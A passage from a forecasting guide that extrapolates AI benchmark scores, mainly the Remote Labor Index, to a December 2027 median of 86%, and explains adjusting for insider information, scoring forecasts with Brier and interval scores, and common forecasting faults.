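| SWE-bench Verified | 55% to 80.9% | 12 | 0.10 | 74% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% to 72.6% | 12 | 0.17 | 89% | 81% |
| Cybench | 35% to 82% | 12 | 0.18 | 89% | 82% |
| GDPval | 39.0% to 84.9% | 8.5 | 0.26 | 96% | 87% |
| APEX-Agents | 30% to 75.5% | 7.5 | 0.26 | 96% | 87% |
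| Remote Labor Index | 4.17% to 41.3% | 9 | 0.31 | 98% | 89% |

Mercor listed the 75.5% for APEX-Agents in late September, for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on version 1.1, so that row mixes versions. OSWorld's tasks also changed during the year. The selection leans towards benchmarks with fast gains, since people keep quoting tests on which AI improves. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a still faster case. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs, though only at the base difficulty.

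A backtest gives mixed results. In February, extending the logit trend since launch would have predicted about 14% for 9 November. In July, extending the trend from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 would have predicted about 40%. The actual 41.3% was close to the July forecast and almost three times the February one. But the July forecast was for only four months ahead, compared with nearly 14 for the December 2027 forecast.

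Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the November jump. If each project were an independent trial, the standard error of the 41.3% score would be 3.2 points, far too small to account for a near doubling of the previous best. Fable 5.2 also did unusually well elsewhere. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Hinchcliffe gives about 169 for GPT-6 Astra, with overlapping margins of error. The Capabilities Index and the Remote Labor Index agree fairly well on the gap between the two models, which is roughly four months of progress on the first and about three months on the second at its speed since February.

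The ceiling is harder to estimate, because the leaderboard has no score for a second freelancer attempting the same projects. Brand and Burnham note that Photoshop and Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux desktop that some agents used, so those agents had to use weaker substitutes. In July, agents still couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game. Better models may overcome all of these limits, but a forecaster shouldn't count on a score of 98%.

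The middle of the twelve results in the table is about 88%. A small deduction makes sense because scores can be published late. GPT-5.5 came out in April, but its score wasn't published until July. Fable 5.2's score appeared on the day of its release, so the delay isn't universal. With the deduction, the forecast's median is 86%.

A defensible 80% range is 65% to 96%. A score of 65% would require slower progress than in any row of the table, but the ceiling could be below 90%, and human grading is expensive, so Scale Labs may not test every strong model. A score above 96% would require both fast progress and a ceiling near 100%.

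The forecast can also be checked sooner, because at 0.18 to 0.26 logits a month the best score would reach 62% to 71% by 31 March 2027. If it is still below 53% by then, progress has been slower than even the SWE-bench Verified row implies, and the median should come down unless Scale Labs has tested no new models.

### Allowing for private information

Buck's judgment that insiders see about 2.5 months ahead is easiest to apply to time horizons. If horizons double every d months, the internal horizon would be 2^(2.5/d) times the public one. That factor is 1.3 to 1.6 at the doubling times METR has found, so a public horizon of 40 hours would suggest about 51 to 65 hours inside the companies.

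These multipliers don't apply to the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success there doesn't fall as projects take people longer, so a longer horizon doesn't convert to a fixed number of points. Models fail at some quick jobs and finish in minutes some that take a person hours. It is better to extrapolate along the logit line. From 41.3%, another 2.5 months would give 48% at the slowest speed in the table and 61% at the fastest. An insider might be seeing a score in that range now.

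But that is no reason to raise the forecast for December 2027. The trend line already includes the expected gains from unreleased models, so adding 2.5 months would count them twice. The insider has to forecast only 11.2 months ahead instead of 13.7, and so can give a somewhat narrower range. An outsider should apply the multiplier only when the question is about models that exist now, released or not.

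A forecaster should move the median when a company reports a result, on the same test or a closely related one, that differs from what the trend predicted. Suppose Scale Labs confirms at the end of January that an unreleased model scored 70%. At 0.18 logits a month, the trend would have reached only 53% by then, so the result is 0.71 logits above the trend. Adding the full difference would raise the median from 86% to 93%. Scores may have a ceiling near 90%, however, so it would be wiser to raise the median only to 90%.

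A statement should only widen the range when it gives a good reason to think the pace may change but not by how much. Anthropic's notice that it had met its threshold for automated research, based partly on expectations about future models, is an example. It could justify raising the top of the range from 96% to 97%. That one-point increase is 0.3 logits, about a month's progress at the pace since February.

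Most other statements should have no effect. A target date without a probability shows only what a company wants, and companies usually praise their next model whatever it will score. Suppose a forecaster gives a 35% chance to a score above 90%, and the company would call its next model a big step forward 95% of the time if that score were coming and 85% of the time if it weren't. Hearing the company say this should raise the forecast only to 38%.

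Real news can be too small to matter to a forecast. If scores rise by 0.2 logits a month, a two-week pause in one company's training lowers its expected score by about 0.1 logits, or roughly one percentage point near 86%. If a rival has the best score, the pause doesn't change the forecast for that score.

### A separate forecast for usefulness

A score of 86% would not mean that AI could do 86% of remote jobs, and Hinchcliffe makes the same point about 41.3%. The forecaster needs a separate question about usefulness, and Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work provide one.

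In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the work by the standards Epoch AI applies to people. In October, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the rubric. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the newest two, met the employee standard.

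So the question could be whether Epoch AI will report, by 31 December 2027, that at least one model has met its employee standard on these tasks. Even the slowest rate of improvement in the table would raise an average of 65% to about 89%. But a model with a high average can still do one task unacceptably, and predicting a verdict on someone's work from rubric scores is much less reliable than extrapolating the scores themselves, so a probability of 60% seems fair. This forecast is informative about work at one small research organisation, but has little bearing on nursing or building maintenance.

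Usefulness may also grow more evenly than scores on the Remote Labor Index. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks, and found broad, continuous improvement with little sign of sudden jumps. That is compatible with the best score on the index nearly doubling with one release. If a project has ten parts that must all be right, an agent that gets each part right 85% of the time completes 20% of such projects, and one that does so 92% of the time completes 43%.

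### Scoring the result

The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and lower scores are better. If a model meets Epoch AI's standard, the 60% forecast scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If none does, it scores 0.6² = 0.36. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. A forecaster who believes an event is 60% likely but states 90% would score 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Given their belief, their expected score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. Stating 60% would give an expected score of 0.24.

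For an 80% range, the interval score is the width of the range plus ten times how far the result falls outside it. Again, lower is better. The table compares the range above with a much narrower one and with one that covers every possible result.

| Result | 65% to 96% | 80% to 90% | 0% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 31 | 10 | 100 |
| 98% | 51 | 90 | 100 |
| 60% | 81 | 210 | 100 |

The multiplier is ten because an 80% range leaves a 10% chance on each side. Lowering the bottom of the range by one point always adds one point for width, and it cuts the penalty by ten points if the result falls below the range, so it is worth doing when the chance of such a result is more than 10%. A 90% range leaves 5% on each side, so its multiplier is 20.

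The median is scored separately, by its distance from the result. The forecaster should compare that distance with the errors of simple baselines recorded on the same day, such as no change (41.3%) and the logit line with no ceiling (98%). If the result is 95%, the median of 86% will be off by 9 percentage points and the logit line by 3, so the logit line will have been closer even if the argument for a ceiling was sensible. One question can't show who forecasts better, so the comparison only becomes informative over many questions.

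### Common faults

| Fault | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| Extending a doubling on a percentage scale | The forecast passes 100%. Doubling 41.3% every three months does so in March 2027. |
| Mistaking better testing for a better model | The jump comes when the tools, budget or judge changed. |
| Picking a convenient starting point | Dropping the oldest score changes the speed a great deal. |
| Counting unreleased models twice | The median rises whenever a company announces that a model is coming. |
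| Giving too narrow a range | The range for next year is no wider than the one for next month. |
| Leaving the question vague | Two people give different answers for the same past date. |
| Changing the subject | A share of projects at the start has become a share of jobs by the end. |
| Keeping only the successes | The forecaster has no dated list that includes the misses and void questions. |
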